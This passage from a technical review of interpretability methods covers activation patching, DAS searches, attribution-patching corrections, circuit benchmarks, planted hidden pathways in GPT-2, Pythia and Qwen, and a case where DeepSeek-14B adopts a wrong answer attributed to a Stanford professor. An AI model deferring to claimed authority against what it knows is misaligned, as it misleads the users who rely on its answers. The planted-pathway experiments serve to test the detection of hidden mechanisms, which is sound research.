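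Whether a departure does harm also depends on the claim. Working through an unused unit may not matter if the experimenter claims only that a direction can control the answer, but it matters a great deal if the claim is that the model normally uses that direction. Grant and colleagues reduced the departures by training DAS to keep its patched activations close to natural ones, and in a 7-billion-parameter model this did not lower accuracy. But the method shrinks both harmless and pernicious departures, and they had no general way to tell the two apart.

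### Planting pathways in real models

Methods for detecting hidden pathways are hard to check because nobody knows which patches in a real model depend on such pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by planting pathways themselves. They ran 1,405,500 interventions on GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, across 928 combinations of model, task, patching site and type of pathway. The main tasks were choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun, and choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

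Each pathway consisted of 24 units in an MLP layer after the patch. Each unit responded to one direction in that layer's input, but only above a threshold slightly higher than any benchmark prompt reached. The units were therefore inactive on every benchmark prompt and did not affect the model's answers, but a patch could activate them by pushing the input past the threshold. Liu and Chen then ran each patch again with the pathways switched off. If a patch had produced the predicted answer before but no longer did, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

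There were four kinds of pathway. In the first, the new units wrote straight to the residual stream. In the second they drove one existing neuron, and in the third they drove 64. Both of these could push the neurons outside their normal range. In the fourth, which Liu and Chen call in-range, the units drove 128 neurons but kept each within its normal range, so only the combination of values was unnatural.

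Measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones did not reliably reveal a wrong mechanism in Liu and Chen's tests. They scored such measures on how well they distinguished wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the pronoun task, two distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, which means that wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. On verb agreement, the best score for these measures was 0.62.

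Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. The distance measures did better, at 0.53 to 0.84, at finding patches that relied mainly on a planted pathway among all patches, including failed ones. But experimenters usually interpret the successful patches, and for those the measures could mislead.

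### Clamping the later neurons

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the patch. For each later MLP neuron, they record the range of values it takes in natural runs that end in the same answer. They then repeat the patched run while holding every such neuron within its range, and measure how much of the model's preference for the new answer disappears:

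HPC = (preference after the patch − preference with clamping) / typical natural preference

Preference here means the logit difference in favour of the new answer, and HPC is 0 if clamping doesn't reduce this preference. Suppose a patch produces a preference of 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and natural runs typically have a preference of 3. HPC is then (4 − 1)/3 = 1, so unnatural activity contributed as much preference as a natural run typically has in total.

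HPC scored between 0.82 and 1.00 in all four models when the pathway involved new units or pushed neurons out of range. Liu and Chen defined the right answer by switching the pathway off. The new units are always 0 on natural prompts, so clamping them does almost the same thing, which partly explains the high scores. Liu and Chen treat these scores as a check that the method works at all.

In-range pathways are a much harder test because every neuron stays within its normal range, so clamping barely changes anything. HPC scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. In GPT-2 it scored 0.94 on agreement but only 0.54 on pronouns.

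Liu and Chen also tried moving each layer's activity towards nearby natural activity before clamping it, which should remove some unnatural combinations. Scores rose to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and to 0.85 in Qwen on agreement. But on pronouns, this version scored only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2. No method they tried reliably detected in-range pathways.

Results for a single set-up can also be unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 experiment on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, so they report averages over many set-ups.

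### Searches that find the planted pathways

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the models with planted pathways. The table gives the percentage of its successful patches in which one of these pathways supplied more than half of the preference for the new answer. "Visible" covers the three kinds of pathway that do not keep every neuron in range.

| Model | Pronouns, visible | Agreement, visible | Pronouns, in-range | Agreement, in-range |
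|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95 | 0.2–7 | 17 | 7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 17–26 | 16 | 18 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 46–47 | 6 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 47–76 | 25 | 38 |

DAS is trained only to produce the predicted answer, so its training doesn't favour the model's own mechanism over an easier one. In GPT-2, the natural signal for agreement is strong, and DAS mostly used it. For pronouns, DAS usually used the visible pathways. These percentages show what a search does when a convenient pathway exists, but not how often one exists. Liu and Chen made their pathways strong enough that a search might use them.

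They then barred DAS from the 32 directions in which activations varied most, and from the direction that an ordinary search had found in the unmodified model. When visible pathways were present, this restricted search still changed 8% to 26% of pronoun answers, depending on the model and pathway. On average, 76% to 100% of those successes relied mainly on a planted pathway. A researcher could easily have taken these successes as evidence that the model stores gender in a second place.

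In GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers. On pronouns with visible pathways, the share of ordinary DAS successes that relied mainly on the planted pathway fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped the restricted search much less, because that search was not allowed to use the normal mechanism. That search succeeded less often with the penalty, and at least 92% of its remaining successes still relied mainly on the planted pathway.

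### What happened in unmodified models

The results were more reassuring when Liu and Chen did not modify the models. For whole-activation patches, average-difference patches and ordinary DAS, the proportion of successful patches with an HPC above 1 was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and zero in Qwen.

In Pythia-6.9B, even the restricted search rarely gave suspicious-looking results. When Liu and Chen barred only the most variable direction and the one that ordinary DAS had found, the search changed 24% to 33% of answers, depending on the task. None of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. The most likely explanation is that the model's normal signal extends beyond the two barred directions.

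In Qwen, the same restricted search produced 154 successes on agreement and 71 on pronouns. HPC was above 1 in 49 of the agreement successes and 10 of the pronoun successes, all from patches at the final token in layer 20. Whole-activation patches there produced no such cases, and ordinary DAS produced 2 in 808 successes. The neurons involved were normally active but had gone outside their usual range, much as in some of the planted pathways.

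Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the correct answer for an unmodified model. Clamping may also exaggerate the reliance on unnatural activity if later components respond to the clamping itself, as they do in self-repair.

The low figures for the other models are also limited evidence. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those through in-range ones. It would therefore have missed almost any natural in-range pathway. HPC also clamps only MLP neurons at the final token, so it could miss a route through attention heads or other tokens. In the two largest models, Liu and Chen checked only every second layer.

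HPC does not clamp attention, which may matter. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole state at most of the places it tested, including places where the whole-state patch had no significant effect. Most of the excess came through attention.

### Whole components and trained directions

The risk is greater for a trained direction than for a whole component, mainly because training selects a direction that produces the effect. A whole-component patch inserts an activation that the component produces on another prompt, so the experimenter has nothing to tune. The patch also keeps the two halves of a misleading direction in their natural proportions, which is why replacing the whole MLP activation in GPT-2 did not have the effect that the trained direction did.

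Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream, because everything earlier layers have computed at that token passes through it. The real signal can bypass an MLP block, so a search inside the block can find something else.

More flexible searches carry more risk. DAS normally searches for linear directions, but some versions first transform the activations with a trained non-linear function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that researchers treat a good fit as enough evidence that a network implements the proposed algorithm. According to Liu and Chen, the paper also shows that a flexible enough transformation can match any network to any algorithm. If so, researchers would learn very little about the network from a good fit.

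Patching a whole component can also mislead, because the inserted activation may be natural on its own but not in combination with the run's other activations. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a component's measured effect also includes its interactions with other components. In GPT-2's circuit for choosing a name, these interactions made some components look more important than they were and hid others completely.

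## Tests of whether a component has been correctly located

No single experiment can rule out all the errors described so far, so a claim that a head is responsible for a behaviour needs support from several. The experimenter should first decide what "responsible" means, because different tests check for different things. Here it means that the head carries information about the current input that the network normally uses for the behaviour.

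### One claim, several tests

If zeroing a head makes a model fail at a task, the easiest next step is to try other replacement values, such as the head's mean output or its output on a similar prompt. If using the mean removes the harm, as it did for head 3 in Gemma-2-2B, zeroing had removed a steady output or disturbed later layers. If the harm remains, the head probably carries information that varies with the input. But a head may look unimportant with every value if other components can compensate for its loss, and a head that only relays information looks as important as the component that produces it.

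Changing a head's output in graded doses tests whether the effect occurs within the head's natural range. The experimenter moves the output in steps from its value on one prompt to its value on another prompt with a different answer, and then past that range. If the answer changes only outside the range, the head's apparent importance depends on an input that later layers don't normally receive. The choice of end points affects what the test can detect, since scaling the output down to zero would not have exposed component A in the small network above. This test doesn't distinguish relays from sources either.

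An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads the residual stream, whereas path patching restricts the change to a chosen route. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) introduced the method to test claims that a behaviour depends on particular routes. To measure a head's direct effect on the output, the experimenter replaces the head's output and holds every later head and MLP block at its clean value. If this effect exceeds that of an ordinary patch, later components have compensated for the change. If patching the direct route alone changes nothing, the head affects the output only through later components.

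Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that look identical in ordinary patching. A head may affect the output only through a later component, or it may affect the output directly while the later component boosts or cancels its signal. Path patching distinguishes them because only the second has a direct path from the head to the output.

A head with a small direct effect can still be important. The table covers three of these interventions on components from the earlier examples: A, which supplies a constant; P, which has a backup; S, which computes the exclusive-or; and R, which copies S's result to the output.

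| Intervention | A | P | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | Behaviour lost | 30% lost | Lost | Lost |
| Set to mean | No change | 30% lost | Lost | Lost |
| Set to mean, later components held | No change | Lost | No change | Lost |

Holding later components reveals P's full contribution, but it also makes S look as irrelevant as A, even though S does the whole computation.

Joint ablation is a more direct test for backups. If removing a head and a suspected backup together does much more damage than the sum of their separate effects, one probably compensates for the loss of the other. The test misses any backup that nobody suspects. Removing more components also creates more disturbance, so the experimenter should compare the result with other joint ablations that do similar damage.

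An ablation may also do harm by disabling a later component, as silencing Nif did to HVC in the finches. To check for this, the experimenter repeats the ablation but sets the later component's output to what it was without the ablation. If the behaviour returns, the harm passed through that component. However, the behaviour would also return if the later component only relayed information from the ablated one, so the test doesn't show whether the ablation disturbed the later component or deprived it of that information.

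Restoring only the later component's average can help tell these apart. In the small network, zeroing A changes B's outputs for the two inputs from 3 and 1 to 1 and 0, which lowers their average by 1.5. Adding 1.5 back on every input gives 2.5 and 1.5, which are on the correct sides of the threshold of 2, so accuracy returns to 100%. A constant carries no information about the input, so B must still have had that information. In the exclusive-or network, zeroing S makes R always output 0, and no constant added to R can restore the right answers. The test can miss more complicated disturbances. For example, if an ablation makes a later head attend to the wrong word, adding a constant will probably not repair it.

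Random components show how much harm to expect from any intervention of the same kind. They should come from the same layer and have outputs of similar size, because some early heads do great harm whatever the task. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, used random directions in this way. They trained a classifier to detect, from a model's activations, whether its written reasoning identified a security flaw in some code. When they replaced the activation along the classifier's direction with its mean, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Five random directions changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. The chosen direction did more than any of them, but a large part of its effect was not special to it. (Only 36 of the 59 pairs of answers contained verdicts that the experimenters' program could read,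 so the true counts may be higher.)

Ablating a component that supplies something every task needs will do much more harm than ablating most random components. Testing unrelated behaviours is therefore a better way to avoid mistaking such a component for a task-specific one. L1H29 in Llama-3.1-8B looked like a mathematics head until the experimenters also tested programming and general knowledge. But a head that affects several tasks may still carry relevant information, since the tasks may use the same information. A head that affects only one task also isn't necessarily specific to it, as with the "Donkey Kong transistors". The most useful controls are close to the original behaviour, such as subtraction for a supposed addition head.

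### Information written into chosen weights

These tests make particular errors less likely, but they don't measure how often a method finds the right place. Measuring that requires networks in which researchers already know the right place. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) created such networks for *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* They used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of a model, chose 1% or 0.1% of its MLP neurons at random, and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model could recite the sentence. They then tested how well five methods could find those neurons.

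All five methods did far better than random guessing. The best, Hard Concrete, trains a mask over many neurons at once to find a small set that preserves the sentence. When a sentence was in 0.1% of the neurons and the method could name 0.5%, it found more than 80% of the neurons that held the sentence in three of the four models. But because it named five times as many neurons as held the sentence, at least 80% of its choices were wrong. The method is therefore good for narrowing a search, but being named by it is weak evidence that any single neuron holds the sentence.

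Chang and colleagues also looked for neurons behind passages that the models had memorised in ordinary training. Nobody knows where these neurons are, so they tested each method by removing the neurons it chose and seeing what the model forgot. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, removing the 0.5% chosen by Hard Concrete lowered accuracy on the target passage by 53.2 percentage points. Choosing neurons by ablating them one at a time gave a drop of 25.9 points, and choosing at random gave 0.3. The effects of removing single neurons therefore poorly predicted the effect of removing many together, as we would expect if some neurons compensate for others.

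Removing the chosen neurons also affected other passages. In a larger Pythia model, removing those chosen by Hard Concrete lowered accuracy by 57.7 points on the target passage and by 14.7 points on other memorised passages. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons chosen for one postal address often damaged recall of other addresses. The method may have been imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for related passages, and the experiment cannot show which because the correct neurons are not known.

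The inserted sentences may be easier to find than ordinary memories, because the training forced a few weights to hold everything. All the methods found more of the right neurons when the sentence was in 0.1% of them than when it was in 1%. *LACUNA* makes the task more realistic. It mixed invented personal details, such as email addresses, into ordinary training text for models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. It divided the invented people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own random 5% of the weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights.

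The developers then tested methods that try to make a model forget. For email addresses in the smaller model, a method called SimNPO removed the information almost as well as a comparison method that knew which weights held it. But SimNPO had changed weights almost everywhere. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its changes distinguished the right weights from the others with a score of 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the comparison method. After further training on unrelated personal details, the model treated with the comparison method revealed the fewest forgotten addresses. (For numerical details the two methods were equally resistant.)

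This agrees with the editing experiments, in which success did not depend on finding where the information was stored. It is weaker evidence against methods that identify a head or an MLP block, because SimNPO does not involve locating anything. The developers also scattered the information across individual weights throughout most of the network, so no single component held it.

### Networks built around a known circuit

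Another approach is to build a network from a program, so that researchers know what each part does. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramar and colleagues, 2023) compiles a readable program into the weights of a transformer. Compiled weights look unlike trained ones, so *InterpBench* trains transformers to carry out the same steps in the same components as compiled transformers do, while preventing the other components from affecting the output.

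*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) used such networks to train a locating method on some known circuits and test it on 16 others. The method estimated how likely each connection between components was to belong to the circuit. Its median score was 0.946 on the same kind of scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Existing methods did about as well.

These high scores are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well the methods would do on ordinary language models. In the test networks, components outside the circuit cannot affect the output, which removes many of the backups and interactions that make components hard to locate in real models. Training can also fail. Of the 30 new networks Tan and colleagues tried to add, only eight reproduced their programs well enough to use. They know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct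 circuit for a real transformer.

### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores

When the true circuit is unknown, researchers usually score a proposed circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) does this for four models and tasks such as choosing a name, arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB, in which three teams entered the part on circuits.

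The benchmark replaces everything outside the circuit with values from a prompt that has a different answer. Unlike the faithfulness score described earlier, its score also subtracts the result of replacing everything:

f = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

where m is the logit difference with only the named part left intact. If the whole model scores 4, the model with everything replaced scores −4, and the circuit scores 2, then f is 6/8, or 0.75.

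The benchmark calculates f for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and combines the results in two ways. The circuit performance ratio rises with f. The circuit-model distance measures how far f is from 1, the whole model's value by definition, so it penalises circuits that do better than the model as well as those that do worse. The difference matters because f, like the earlier faithfulness score, can exceed that of the whole model. One method had a performance ratio of 3.20 on the name-choosing task in Gemma-2, which makes its circuits a poor description of what the model does.

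A low distance is better evidence, but it doesn't establish location either. If two components carry the same information, a circuit containing only one of them may reproduce the behaviour even if the model relies more on the other. The circuit can also omit a necessary component that behaves the same on both prompts.

Arad and colleagues list some methods' scores on InterpBench, where the circuits are known, alongside the same methods' distances on real models. The methods below are versions of edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. The versions marked IG take the average of the gradients over several steps between two prompts.

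| Method | Known circuits (higher is better) | Distance, names in GPT-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| EAP with means | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP with values from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Using values from another prompt instead of means cut the distance to about a tenth but slightly lowered the score on known circuits. The three methods with the same distance on GPT-2 also differed in how well they found known circuits. The comparison is rough, because the networks differ and the distance test uses values from another prompt, which favours methods that do the same. Still, it shows that the method that is best at finding known circuits need not produce the circuits that best reproduce a behaviour.

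The task in the competition's other part was to locate features instead of circuits. A team submitted a place in the model and a way to read a concept from the activations there, and the benchmark tested whether changing the concept changed the model's answer as predicted. Only one team entered, and it improved on earlier scores by using flexible, non-linear methods. These gains are hard to interpret as evidence that the features were correctly located, because experiments with planted pathways show that a search can get the right answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

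### When gradients give the wrong estimate

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component, which is too slow for a large search. Attribution patching estimates many effects from a single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how each number in the network affects the output. For each component, it multiplies the gradient (how fast the output score changes as the activation changes) by the change the patch would make to the activation.

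Attribution patching's estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly with the activation. Suppose the score is the square of the activation, and a patch would change the activation from 1 to 3. The score would rise from 1 to 9, an increase of 8. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient at 1, which is 2, by the change in activation, which is also 2, and predicts an increase of 4. Errors like this can make it miss components with real effects, and *AtP* (2024) identified two kinds of failure that cause this.

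Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the size and cause of these errors in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They found that the errors usually come mainly from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, rather than from the patched component's own curved response. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

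Their correction adds a term for the whole network:

corrected effect = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation, g is the gradient, and H contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. In the example, H is 2 and the extra term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4. Adding it gives the true increase of 8. For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the change into several steps and correct each one.

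The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the full range of effects, for the five heads or neurons with the largest true effects.

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

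The five-step correction works very well for choosing names in GPT-2 and Llama, but it removes little of the error for facts, so gradient estimates for facts remain unreliable. One possible reason is that the factual prompts contained a random replacement word, which may have changed the activations too much for a few steps to follow. In Pythia, a single correction step more than doubled the error.

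Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, which is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. In GPT-2, attention head L4H11 had the seventh-largest effect when they measured it exactly, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. Its warning score was 1.32, above their threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th. In Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were wrong by more than half. But only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large, so the score is better for choosing what to recheck than for rejecting an estimate.

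*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) instead proposes patching a small set of components exactly and using the errors in their estimates to adjust the estimates for the rest. This should help if, as the paper reports, a few components account for most of the error and each component's error is similar across prompts for the same task.

Both corrections treat the result of exact patching as the right answer, so neither can locate a component more accurately than exact patching does, and backups and relays can still mislead the experimenter. Experimenters can reasonably use gradients to choose candidates for the tests above, but they should also patch some low-ranked components exactly, because a component that the gradient estimate misses will never reach those tests.

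### When no compact location turns up

Sometimes a behaviour is easy to produce but no single place seems responsible for it. Li and colleagues gave 398 multiple-choice questions to DeepSeek-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. One version of each question included a claim that a Stanford professor believed a particular wrong answer. The model chose that answer 112 times, including on 48 questions it had answered correctly without the hint. On those 48 questions, hints from a professor also influenced another model, QwQ-32B, more than the other kinds of hint did.

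The researchers ran seven patching tests to find where the hint had its effect. They took activations from the run without the hint, inserted them into the run with the hint, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards the right answer. Patching a site specific to the effect should move the preference back more in cases where the hint had changed the answer than in matched cases where it had not.

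One test scanned six layers at the last 24 tokens, 144 sites in all, using 33 changed cases and 33 controls. Some sites seemed to separate the two groups. But when the researchers patched the selected sites together, and when they chose sites on some cases and tested them on others, the controls recovered more than the changed cases. The apparent separation may have come partly from picking the best of 144 sites. None of the other tests found a reliable difference either.

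Li and colleagues suggest that the influence of authority may be spread across the model and vary with context, or that their methods were too limited to find it. Their measure of recovery adds to the uncertainty, because they limited each score to between 0 and 1 and the same change in logits could give different scores in different cases. The negative differences are therefore not good evidence that a mechanism is absent.

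The professor's hint may also have changed the model's written reasoning, in which case it could influence the answer through hundreds of earlier words. Patching a few sites near the end might then fail even if a compact mechanism had first responded to the hint.

Other evidence makes a distributed mechanism plausible. Chang and colleagues found that removing a fixed number of neurons from GPT-2 XL usually erased a memorised passage more effectively when the neurons came from many layers than when they all came from one. Layer 1 was the exception, but removing neurons there also harmed the model's memory of other passages.

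Researchers could check whether the seven tests could have detected a compact mechanism by planting one of similar strength in DeepSeek-14B and running the same tests. If the tests detected it, their failure on the professor's hints would be much stronger evidence that the real mechanism is spread out. If they missed it, that failure would be little evidence of how the model processes the hints.
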